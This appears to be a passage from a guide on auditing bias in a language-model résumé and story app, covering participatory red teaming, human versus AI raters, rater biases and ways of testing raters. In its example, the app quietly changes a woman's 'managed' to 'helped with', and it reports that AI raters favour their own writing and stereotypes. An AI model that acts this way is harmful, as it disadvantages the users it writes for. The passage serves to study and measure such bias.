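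*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that prompting a finished system is too narrow, and that the public should have more say in evaluating harms. *Red teaming LLMs as socio technical practice* finds that practitioners tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the specific user. To avoid this, the company could ask a 58-year-old woman to draft her own résumé with the app, then review it with her. She may notice that the app changed "managed" to "helped with", which a count of missing jobs would not detect.

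### Human raters and AI raters

A program can count pronouns, but somebody has to judge whether a story is demeaning. At 30 seconds per story, a person needs 25 hours to read 3,000 stories, and using two raters doubles that. A company will therefore be tempted to use another language model as the rater.

AI raters have biases of their own. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) lists several known ones, such as favouring longer answers, answers in a certain position and the rater's own writing. Using several AI raters evens out their differences but can't remove a bias they share. *BiasScope* (2026) lists social biases worth checking for, such as higher scores for text that fits a gender stereotype or contains certain names, but the list doesn't include measurements. *StereoTales* found that models also tend to underrate the harm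 of stereotypes about income and education.

Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that human and AI ratings of bias generally rose together, but people used a narrower range of scores and often disagreed about individual answers. Even when people and models agree, they may share a prejudice, and *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) explicitly warns that agreement with human ratings doesn't establish fairness.

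A sensible compromise is to have AI raters sort the stories and people read the uncertain ones. In a deliberately difficult sample, Gan and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three AI raters matched the final human label 75.9% of the time, and 91.3% of the time when all three agreed. People should also read a random sample of the stories that the AI raters passed, because raters that share a bias can all agree on the wrong label.

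The company can test the raters before relying on them. It could give them the same story with names from different groups and see whether the scores change. It could also mix in some demeaning stories, chosen by people from the groups concerned, and count how many the raters catch. If they catch only half, no flags in 3,000 stories would mean the true rate of demeaning stories is probably below 0.2%, not 0.1%.
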